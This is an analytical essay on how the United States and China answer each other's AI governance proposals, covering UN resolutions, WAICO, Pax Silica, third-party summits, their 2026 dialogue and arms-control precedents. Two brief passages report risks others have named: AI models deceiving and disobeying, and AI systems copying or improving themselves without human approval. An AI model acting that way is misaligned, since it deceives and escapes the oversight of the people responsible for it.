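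The difference in subject probably helped as much as the negotiations. Fu called the two AI texts complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and his own as focused on capacity-building. Poorer countries had something to gain from both. No state had to reject one to support the other, whereas the cyber drafts were much closer substitutes.

China's support for the American text in March may also have made it easier for Washington to support the Chinese one in July. If each government backed its rival's text partly to win support for its own, some of the support came from this exchange rather than from approval of the text. In that case, a rival's sponsorship could raise acceptance.

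Passing a text without a vote also hides weak support. A government that dislikes a resolution, or its sponsor, can let it through rather than stand alone against more than a hundred others. Co-sponsorship is somewhat better evidence of support because a government must deliberately and publicly sign on, though signing a non-binding text commits it to little.

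## How have governments answered AI proposals from Washington and Beijing?

Washington and Beijing supported each other's AI resolutions at the General Assembly in 2024, but each has stayed out of the initiatives the other runs elsewhere. China has not endorsed the American declaration on military AI, and the United States has not joined China's new AI organization. US officials have also drafted a warning to partners that might join it. The two governments have had more success in direct talks. In 2024 they affirmed human control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

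The evidence here is what states did and what officials said publicly. No two proposals were identical, though two contained similar sentences about nuclear weapons.

A government might refuse a proposal because of its sponsor, its terms or its forum, or because it opposes international rules altogether. Each explanation predicts a different response. A government that objects to the sponsor should accept similar terms from another sponsor, while one that objects to the terms should refuse them from anyone. If the forum is the problem, moving the talks should make the government more willing to accept. A government that wants no international rules should refuse even drafts from friendly governments.

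### The American declaration on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, and revised it that November. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't ban any weapons. States that endorse it say they will review military AI for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate the systems, and test the systems throughout their working lives. They also say they will keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

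By late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and most NATO members, as well as states outside the American alliances, such as Singapore and Malawi. China, Russia and India had not. India is a partner of the United States, so a state could evidently decline without being hostile to the sponsor.

China explained its position only in general terms. On the day of the launch, its representative in The Hague, Tan Jian, said that countries should oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI, and should work through the United Nations. The remark about hegemony was presumably aimed at the United States. The rest of his statement was about the choice of forum, and he did not object to any particular clause.

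That same week, China and the United States both supported the summit's own call to action on military AI, which came from the Dutch hosts, an American ally. The call to action was vaguer than the American declaration, so American sponsorship may not have been the only obstacle to China's endorsing the declaration. The call to action mostly invited states to keep talking and to develop national policies, whereas the declaration listed specific practices, many of which the Pentagon had already adopted. The United States could therefore endorse the declaration without changing much, while China would have been adopting standards that its rival had written for itself.

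The forum is a less convincing explanation, because China abstained on a United Nations resolution that demanded little and came from a neutral country. In November 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee voted on an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with China among the eight states that abstained.

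China has proposed some international rules on AI, but it seems reluctant to accept outside expectations about its military AI. American sponsorship may have added to that reluctance, though its abstention on Austria's proposal suggests that China would have been wary anyway. But an abstention is a mild response, and one vote isn't enough to be sure.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The February 2023 version of the American declaration called on states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this provision from the November version. China endorsed neither version, so the provision can't have been its only objection.

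In November 2024, however, China accepted a similar sentence. At their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's position had shifted over the previous two years.

| Date | Occasion | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2023** | The American declaration, with the nuclear sentence | Does not endorse it |
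| **November 2023** | Biden and Xi meet in California | Agrees to hold talks on AI, but makes no nuclear commitment |
| **May 2024** | The United States publicly asks China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment to human control, and holds AI talks with China in Geneva | Makes no commitment, and complains about American technology restrictions |
| **July 2024** | A dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan | Suspends arms-control talks with the United States |
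| **September 2024** | A summit on military AI in Seoul, whose final document has a similar nuclear sentence | Does not endorse it |
| **November 2024** | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Agrees to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The United States wanted this commitment throughout, so US sponsorship can't explain why China changed its answer, although it might help explain why the change took so long.

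The Lima sentence was narrower than the 2023 sentence because it covered only the nuclear decision itself. The 2023 sentence covered actions that inform such a decision, which could include analyzing early-warning data, so a government that wanted AI to help detect incoming missiles could accept the Lima sentence more easily.

The form had also changed, because the two presidents made the Lima statement together and China did not have to add its name to an American document. Two months earlier, China had also declined to endorse the Seoul text, which South Korea had sponsored, so replacing the United States with one of its allies as sponsor had not been enough to win China's endorsement.

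Timing may also have mattered. Donald Trump had won the presidential election 11 days before the Lima meeting, and Xi may have wanted to end on good terms with Biden or to get the commitment on record before Trump took office. The two governments have not published an account of their talks, so outsiders cannot tell which of these changes mattered most.

The agreement also included no verification, and it required no change from a state that already kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons. China's acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an American proposal to limit AI systems it wanted to build.

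### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting about China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a list of principles. It calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, giving developing countries a larger voice, and respecting other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI. It also states China's support for discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI.

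Other parts of the initiative were clearly directed at American policy. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before Xi's announcement. An American president who endorsed the initiative would have been criticising his own government's policy, which was reason enough to stay out, whichever country had proposed it.

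The initiative was not a treaty, so no government had to sign or reject it. Two weeks later the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which dealt with AI risks without condemning export controls. Washington was evidently willing to join Beijing in general statements about AI safety.

But the terms may not fully explain the response, because the Chinese resolution that Washington supported in July 2024 was also hard to reconcile with chip controls. Negotiation and an exchange of support may have helped that resolution, but Washington could also have been more willing to accept China's ideas in a United Nations text than in an initiative under Xi's name. That would be an effect of both the sponsor and the forum.

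### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China turned its principles into an institution fairly quickly. It proposed a global AI cooperation organization on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders included China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

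The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to beneficial, safe and fair AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists increasing access to AI technologies and services as an aim. None of these aims would limit what a member's laboratories may build or require inspections of them.

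Membership grew over the summer. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Membership had reached 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. These figures are for signatories, and many governments also have to ratify such an agreement at home before it binds them.

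A month after its agreement opened for signature, WAICO had 38 members, equal to about a fifth of the United Nations. More than 140 states had sponsored China's AI resolution in 2024, so most of those sponsors had not signed. Some may have been slow. Others may have been willing to sponsor a resolution but not to join a permanent body based in Shanghai, perhaps because of the cost or because they expected Washington to object.

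China won some prominent support from outside its government. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Both men were guests at a Chinese event, and Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, chose the quotations.

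### Washington tells its partners to choose

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. It had seven founding members and grew to about two dozen by the following summer. In June 2026, 35 countries signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement", which expresses a shared vision of AI without imposing rules.

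In August, Reuters reviewed a draft State Department letter warning those 35 countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. American officials planned to exclude countries that also joined China's framework. The draft was undated and did not name China or WAICO. Reuters could not determine when officials would send it or whether they would change it first.

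An American official gave the reason more openly, telling Reuters anonymously that a country could hardly be a trusted partner while joining "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". This is unusually direct evidence that the sponsor's identity mattered, because the official mentioned who had designed WAICO and not any particular clause in its agreement. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would stifle progress on AI and serve nobody's interests.

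AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, a blog post on the American response, points out that Pax Silica deals with minerals, energy, chips and manufacturing, while WAICO deals with standards, training and regulation. On paper, a country could therefore join both without breaking a promise to either. If so, Washington's objection has less to do with WAICO's terms and more to do with its sponsor.

But Washington may have reasonable worries that neither text mentions. Pax Silica aims to reduce members' reliance on adversaries for chips, minerals and AI models. A country that gets Chinese models and training through WAICO could become more reliant on China, and it might pass on what it learns from American partners. Those worries would be much smaller if Switzerland had founded the same organization. As with the Baruch Plan, the sponsor's identity changes what the terms would do, so the suspicion may rest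 partly on evidence.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups when Reuters reported on the letter. According to *Tug-of-War*, a person familiar with the American position took the small overlap as a sign that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China. The overlap is only weak evidence of this. Two groups of about 24 and 38 states, drawn at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, would share four or five members on average, and one or none about 3% of the time. With WAICO's original 29 members, the chance of sharing one or none is about 9%.

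Pax Silica looked for countries with chip factories, capital or minerals, while China appealed mainly to developing countries, so few governments would probably have joined both groups even if none had turned either down. By contrast, when two cyber drafts were put to a vote in 2018, 81 governments supported both. Joining both AI groups requires more of a government than casting two votes, and exposes it to more pressure.

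### Does Washington object to China or to global rules?

The United States also rejects global AI governance when China isn't the sponsor. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member and isn't run by China. Kratsios criticised it in the same speech for its atmosphere of fear, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

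Other American officials have taken the same position. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through opportunity rather than restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that no global regulator would secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Trump repeated his opposition to global rules on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that Xi hosted in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

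Washington's opposition to any global AI body makes it hard to tell whether the sponsor's identity affected its decision on WAICO. If the administration rated such a body at 3 out of 100 before considering who proposed it, a Chinese sponsor could lower the rating by at most 3 points, so even a strong prejudice against China would be hard to detect. The United States would very probably have stayed out of a Swiss or UN version of WAICO as well.

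Washington does support some international texts, however. It wrote the AI Opportunity Statement and wants Pax Silica members to treat their signatures as commitments. It opposes central control and rules that restrict AI companies. WAICO's published aims contain little of either, so that objection applies less well to WAICO than it would to a global regulator. Washington may expect WAICO to become such a regulator, or it may dislike any Chinese-led body, whatever it does.

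The draft letter is better evidence that the proposer's identity matters than the American refusal to join, because opposition to global rules gives the United States a reason to stay out but little reason to keep other countries out. Nearly all of the 35 countries belong to the United Nations, which also runs a forum that Washington dislikes, but the anonymous official's complaint about a rival's design would not apply to that forum. Most plausibly, opposition to global rules explains most of the American refusal, and China's sponsorship explains most of the pressure on partners.

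American policy has also changed with the president. The Biden administration sponsored the declaration on military AI, led one UN resolution on AI and supported China's in 2024. Washington is now working against WAICO, although its aims overlap a good deal with those of China's resolution, since both promise developing countries better access to AI. China sponsored both, so the sponsor's identity alone can't explain the opposite American responses. The administration changed between the two proposals, but their form also differed, because a resolution, unlike WAICO, creates no permanent institution.

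China has signed or supported texts from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and it regularly asks the United Nations to do more. Its record is therefore weaker evidence that a government will refuse rules no matter who proposes them. Its refusals are mostly in military AI, where it would have more to lose.

### Two readings of the Chinese proposals

Some observers think that China's proposals come from a real fear of advanced AI. MIRI's memo collects evidence for this view. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control, including monitoring and emergency response systems. TC260, China's leading standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, wrote in September 2026 that AI's development might exceed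 people's ability to anticipate and control it, and listed disobedience and deception by AI models among the risks.

Domestic documents deserve more weight than speeches to foreign audiences as evidence of China's sincerity. A government that wanted only prestige could give the same speeches, but a technical framework for China's own developers is harder to explain as diplomacy. Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference. Suppose a sincere government would give the speeches with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. An observer who began with a 50% belief in China's sincerity should then raise it only to about 53%. If a sincere government would publish the framework with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.4, the same observer should move from 50% to about 67%.

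MIRI compiled the list to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it doesn't show how many Chinese officials disagree. The list also includes independent-minded scientists alongside officials. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned that AI could cause human extinction and has signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. His views show that the concern exists in respectable Chinese institutions, but he does not set policy. Domestic documents can also serve purposes other than safety, because a government that censors information has political reasons to want control of AI.

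A second reading is that China wants to constrain the leader in AI or win influence among developing countries. It almost certainly wants the influence. Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call, and at the same event he argued that no single country should monopolise AI. China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to state media. Chinese companies also benefit when other countries adopt their models. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million in 2026 for Google's Gemma, according to ChinaTechNews, which cited figures from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

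The evidence that China wants to slow American AI is weaker. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot", and a government that is behind gains if everyone slows down. But neither the 2023 initiative nor WAICO's published aims would limit how powerful an American company could make its systems. They put more pressure on American export controls, so China is more likely to be targeting American chip policy than American laboratories. A future Chinese proposal to cap training computation would be much stronger evidence that China wants to slow American AI.

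The two readings can both be true. A government can fear losing control of AI and also want credit for leading the response, and the United States had similarly mixed motives when Eisenhower proposed Open Skies. Commitments that required China to give something up would be better evidence of its motives. Promising access to AI requires little sacrifice while Chinese companies are giving models away, but Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models. Applying those restrictions to WAICO's members would undercut the promise of access.

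In September, Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. Because Beijing has shown an interest in safety, opponents of American politicians who support AI safeguards may now describe those safeguards as Chinese ideas, even where American researchers proposed them first.

### The dialogue of 2026

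The Trump administration rejected global rules but agreed to discuss AI with China directly. The two presidents agreed to hold talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Tug-of-War*, the agenda was the risks of the most advanced models and how to keep those models from non-state actors. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the next summit.

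At that summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also announced a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Washington and Beijing used different names for the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump had told the General Assembly days earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said it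 valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of adopting it.

The different names may be trivial, but they let each president describe the dialogue at home in his own words. They could also hide a disagreement about what it should cover. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, while "AI" also covers chips, trade and ordinary software. If American officials expect to discuss only the most advanced systems and Chinese officials also want to discuss export controls, the disagreement will emerge when talks begin.

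On or shortly before 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out Washington's aims for its AI talks with Beijing. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Bessent also warned against illusions about their differences.

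Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China had objected. Xi nevertheless asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

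BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more substantial result, but the other accounts of the meeting do not mention guardrails, so the claim needs confirmation. The leaders did discuss AI by the November deadline, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

The forum and the terms are a good explanation for why Washington accepts this dialogue and refuses global ones. Only two governments take part, so neither can be outvoted, and nothing announced so far limits what American companies may build. China also deals with the United States as an equal, without signing a text that Washington wrote for dozens of countries.

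An incident channel is even more valuable when the other country is a rival. If an AI system attacked American networks from servers in China, Washington would need to know quickly whether Beijing had ordered the attack. A similar channel with a friendly country would be less useful because Washington would be less likely to suspect an attack. But the channel would work only if each government believed what the other told it, and in November Bessent was still describing it as being set up.

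## What makes a proposal easier for rivals to accept?

Diplomats have overcome a rival's suspicion of a proposal by asking a third state to sponsor it, writing it jointly, passing the idea through scientists, acting before there was a deal, and recruiting hawks at home to defend it. Each approach has worked at least once, usually when the rival already had a reason to want the terms. Nearly all the evidence comes from what states did, and nobody offered the same texts under a rival's name for comparison.

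### Third-party sponsors

Washington could infer little about what suits Beijing from a Swiss proposal, unlike a Chinese one, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader would have to sign the other's document. A third-party sponsor may also help each leader win domestic support, since publics tend to prefer agreements led by the United Nations.

The table shows how the United States and China answered eleven prominent AI texts from third parties. The figures for Bletchley, Seoul and A Coruña come from the hosts: the UK government (2023), the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Those for The Hague, Paris and New Delhi come from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, ANI and Daily Sabah's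 *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The later votes are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

| Text | Sponsor | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
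| **Military AI, The Hague, Feb 2023** | Netherlands, South Korea | 57 states | Joined | Joined |
| **AI safety, Bletchley, Nov 2023** | Britain | 28 states and the EU | Joined | Joined |
| **Autonomous weapons, UN committee, Nov 2023** | Austria | 164 to 5 | For | Abstained |
| **Military AI, Seoul, Sept 2024** | South Korea, Netherlands | 61 states | Joined | Stayed out |
| **AI in general, Paris, Feb 2025** | France, India | 58 states, the EU and the African Union | Refused | Joined |
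| **Autonomous weapons, UN, Dec 2025** | Austria | 164 to 6 | Against | Abstained |
| **Military AI, UN, Dec 2025** | Netherlands, South Korea | 167 to 5 | Against | Apparently for |
| **AI in nuclear command, UN, Dec 2025** | States without nuclear weapons | 118 to 9 | Against | Abstained |
| **Military AI, A Coruña, Feb 2026** | Spain | 45 states | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| **Members of the UN scientific panel on AI, Feb 2026** | UN secretary-general | 117 to 2 | Against | For |
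| **AI in general, New Delhi, Feb 2026** | India | 86 states and two organisations | Joined | Joined |

Only three of the eleven had both governments' support, and those three required so little that a government could sign them without changing anything. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy. The Hague text (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) mainly calls for further discussion. The New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments, and the United States endorsed it at the same summit where its representative rejected global governance of AI.

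US support depended more on who was president than on who sponsored the text. The United States supported all four of the texts in the table that came up under Biden, but only one of the seven that came up under Trump. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored three of these texts. The United States accepted the first two, in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the third, a 2025 United Nations resolution, even though it did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva.

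China's responses are harder to classify. It has been most reluctant to accept proposals about weapons, but it did not oppose the 2025 UN resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea, a year after it declined to endorse the Seoul text from the same two sponsors. The forum may explain the difference, since at the Hague summit China recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. The resolution was also less demanding than the Seoul text.

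The Spanish summit in A Coruña suggests that weakening a text isn't enough either. An international commission that the Dutch had announced in 2023 recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but the Spanish document left this out, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The Seoul text had included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. China accepted neither text, so that sentence can't have been its only objection in Seoul. The United States accepted the Seoul text but not the Spanish one, even though the Spanish one omitted the sentence.

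Support from other states fell too. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed at the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, and the Spanish list later reached 45. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The list slightly supports this, since it contains 24 of NATO's 32 members but not Poland or the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia. Those four may have had other reasons for not signing, such as wanting new weapons quickly.

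Few of these sponsors were neutral between the United States and China. Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea, France and Spain are all American allies. The Dutch also limit exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, which gives them some leverage but makes them look less impartial. China signed Britain's declaration but abstained on Austria's resolution, even though Austria is outside NATO and has no such dispute with China. The terms of the proposals seem to have mattered more than the sponsor's neutrality.

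Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command even though they had already committed themselves to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, which had affirmed the same principle jointly with the United States, abstained. The resolution demanded human control over whole command and communications systems, not just the decision to fire, and it did so "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". A nuclear power could object to either point, so these governments may not have been turning down their own policy because someone else had written it.

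Rivals can also bring their disputes into a neutral body, as happened with the scientific panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that in August 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution establishing the panel and a global dialogue on AI. Spain and Costa Rica had steered the negotiations, and no government forced a vote. Six months later the United States forced a vote on the panel's 40 members, calling the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach". American allies voted for the members alongside Russia and China, according to Newsday. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because one member was a Russian nominee who, it said, had close ties to Russian state institutions. Its concern about a conflict of interest may be fair, but Ukraine evidently looked into the nominee's ties because an enemy had nominated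 that person.

Third parties also have few ways to reward or pressure a government that refuses their proposals. In November 2026 Austria and six other states asked a Geneva conference on conventional weapons to start negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Because the conference works by consensus, any one of those three could block a deal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without settling whether it would be binding.

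Third-party sponsorship has mostly won support from states other than the United States and China. Those two supported texts that asked for almost nothing. Even this has some value, because a summit gets the rivals to meet and a vague text can lead to a stricter one. But on military AI, later texts won less support from the two powers.

### Joint and mediated texts

If rivals write a proposal together, neither has to accept the other's. On 24 August 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, so each could tell its allies that it was supporting its own text. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two governments hadn't yet agreed on it.

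The two governments had already settled most of the terms in private, so the identical drafts didn't produce the agreement, but they let both sides avoid appearing to give in. The governments used the same arrangement again in 1971 for a treaty banning biological weapons.

When rivals draft a proposal together, they can become less suspicious of each other but make other states more suspicious of them both. The non-proliferation treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons, and many other governments saw it as a bargain between the superpowers at everyone else's expense. France and China joined only in 1992, and India never has, though India had ample reason to object to the terms whoever wrote them. An AI treaty drafted by the United States and China could meet the same objection if it restricted other countries' laboratories more than their own.

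Negotiators who draft a proposal together also need their governments' support. In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, put together a package on intermediate-range missiles. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and kept out the American Pershing II. The officials in Washington and Moscow who had to approve the package had not helped write it, and both governments turned it down.

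A mediator can write the text instead. In the single-text procedure, which Roger Fisher and William Ury describe in *Getting to Yes*, the mediator drafts a proposal and asks each side what is wrong with it, without asking either to accept it. The mediator revises the draft and repeats the process until it can't be improved further, and only then asks the parties to say yes or no. By that point each side has shaped the text, and neither can easily tell which clauses came from the other. Neither has made an open concession that the other could treat as the new starting point.

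President Carter's team used this procedure with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. By Fisher and Ury's count, the Americans went through about 23 drafts in 13 days. The talks led to a lasting peace treaty the following year. The part of the accords on Palestinian self-government largely failed, and the Palestinians had not taken part in the drafting.

The procedure was only one reason the talks produced a treaty. Egypt wanted Sinai back, Israel wanted peace with its strongest neighbour, and the United States could offer both of them a lot of aid. A mediator without money or military power might have failed to secure a treaty, even with 23 equally good drafts.

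At the Camp David talks of July 2000, Palestinian negotiators came to regard the American mediators' proposals as Israeli ones. Robert Malley, who was on the American team, and Hussein Agha later wrote that the Americans had promised to show Israel their ideas in advance. The Palestinians' suspicion removed the main benefit of having a mediator, but it wasn't the only reason the talks failed. The parties also disagreed about Jerusalem, refugees and much else.

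Some invented numbers help to show when hiding a proposal's author is worth the risk. Suppose a government would accept a plan with probability 0.40 under the rival's name and 0.55 under a mediator's, but only 0.20 if it discovered that the mediator had concealed the rival's authorship. If p is the chance of discovery, concealment helps when

0.55(1 − p) + 0.20p > 0.40

which requires p to be below about 0.43. Governments leak, and intelligence agencies read each other's messages, so a secret shared by three delegations may well fail that test. Openly joint drafting doesn't have this problem.

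### Scientists as a private channel

Scientists can pass an idea to a rival state without anyone having to answer it officially. A Soviet physicist who found an American argument convincing could present it to the Soviet government himself, so his superiors would hear it from a fellow Soviet.

Something like this may have happened with missile defence. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences against missiles would only speed up the arms race. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defence was obviously moral. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista gives part of the credit to Soviet scientists who had debated the question with Americans at private meetings and then made the argument against missile defences in Moscow.

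The Soviet government rejected an American official's argument for limiting missile defence, then later accepted much the same argument when its own scientists supported it. This looks like a sponsor effect, but by then the Soviet government also had new reasons to want limits, whoever was arguing for them. It had found missile defence difficult and expensive, and the United States had begun to build its own system.

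In 1986, Soviet and American scientists moved from discussing how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests to setting up instruments. That May, Gorbachev's adviser Velikhov and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel organised a meeting on monitoring in Moscow. Within days, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to place seismic stations near the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Nuclear explosions send waves through the ground, and a nearby station can detect much smaller explosions than a distant one can. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan.

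The project gave Americans direct evidence against the claim that Moscow would never allow inspection. It also gave Soviet reformers a working example to show their military. Nobody can say how much this contributed to Soviet acceptance of on-site inspectors the next year, since Gorbachev was already moving toward accepting them.

The United States still kept testing. The stations were a private channel, but they depended on official permission. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Soviet military insisted that the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

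The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent today. They bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. They began in Britain in 2023 and met in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for evidence that advanced systems remain under human control.

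Chinese and American researchers sign the same statements, so an official in either country can cite these statements without quoting a rival government. Chinese officials have since expressed similar worries about loss of control. It is unclear whether the dialogues influenced these officials, because the same scientists also advise people at home and write papers that officials can read.

Velikhov's group had two advantages that the AI dialogues seem to lack. Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev directly, and the seismologists brought home data instead of a joint statement. In a similar AI project, American and Chinese engineers might work together to test whether an inspector can tell what a data centre's chips are computing. They could use old chips that neither government minds exposing. Even this would need approval from security officials on both sides. American participants could be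 accused of naivety or of helping a rival, and Chinese participants may not be free to disagree with their government.

### Acting first

A government can also skip the proposal and take a step by itself. The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the best-known version in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government using it would follow roughly these rules:

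- It announces in advance that it intends to reduce tension, and describes each step before taking it.
- It takes the step on schedule, and invites the rival to respond without making the step conditional on a promise.
- It chooses steps that the rival can check and that leave its own ability to retaliate intact.
- If the rival responds, it takes a somewhat larger step, and if the rival exploits the situation, it resists and then returns to the plan.

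The rival can answer with a step of its own choosing and present it as its own idea. It never has to accept anyone's text, so there is no sponsored document to devalue.

Small steps are weak evidence of good intentions, which is why Osgood wanted a series of them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a rival is sincere, and that a sincere government is 1.5 times as likely as an insincere one to take a given step. One step raises the estimate to only 0.39, but five raise it to 0.76 if each is independent evidence. A hawk might reply that an insincere government would plan all five in advance as a single trick, in which case the last four add nothing and the estimate stays at 0.39. Varied steps over a long period are harder to dismiss, because an insincere government has to give up more the longer it keeps up the trick.

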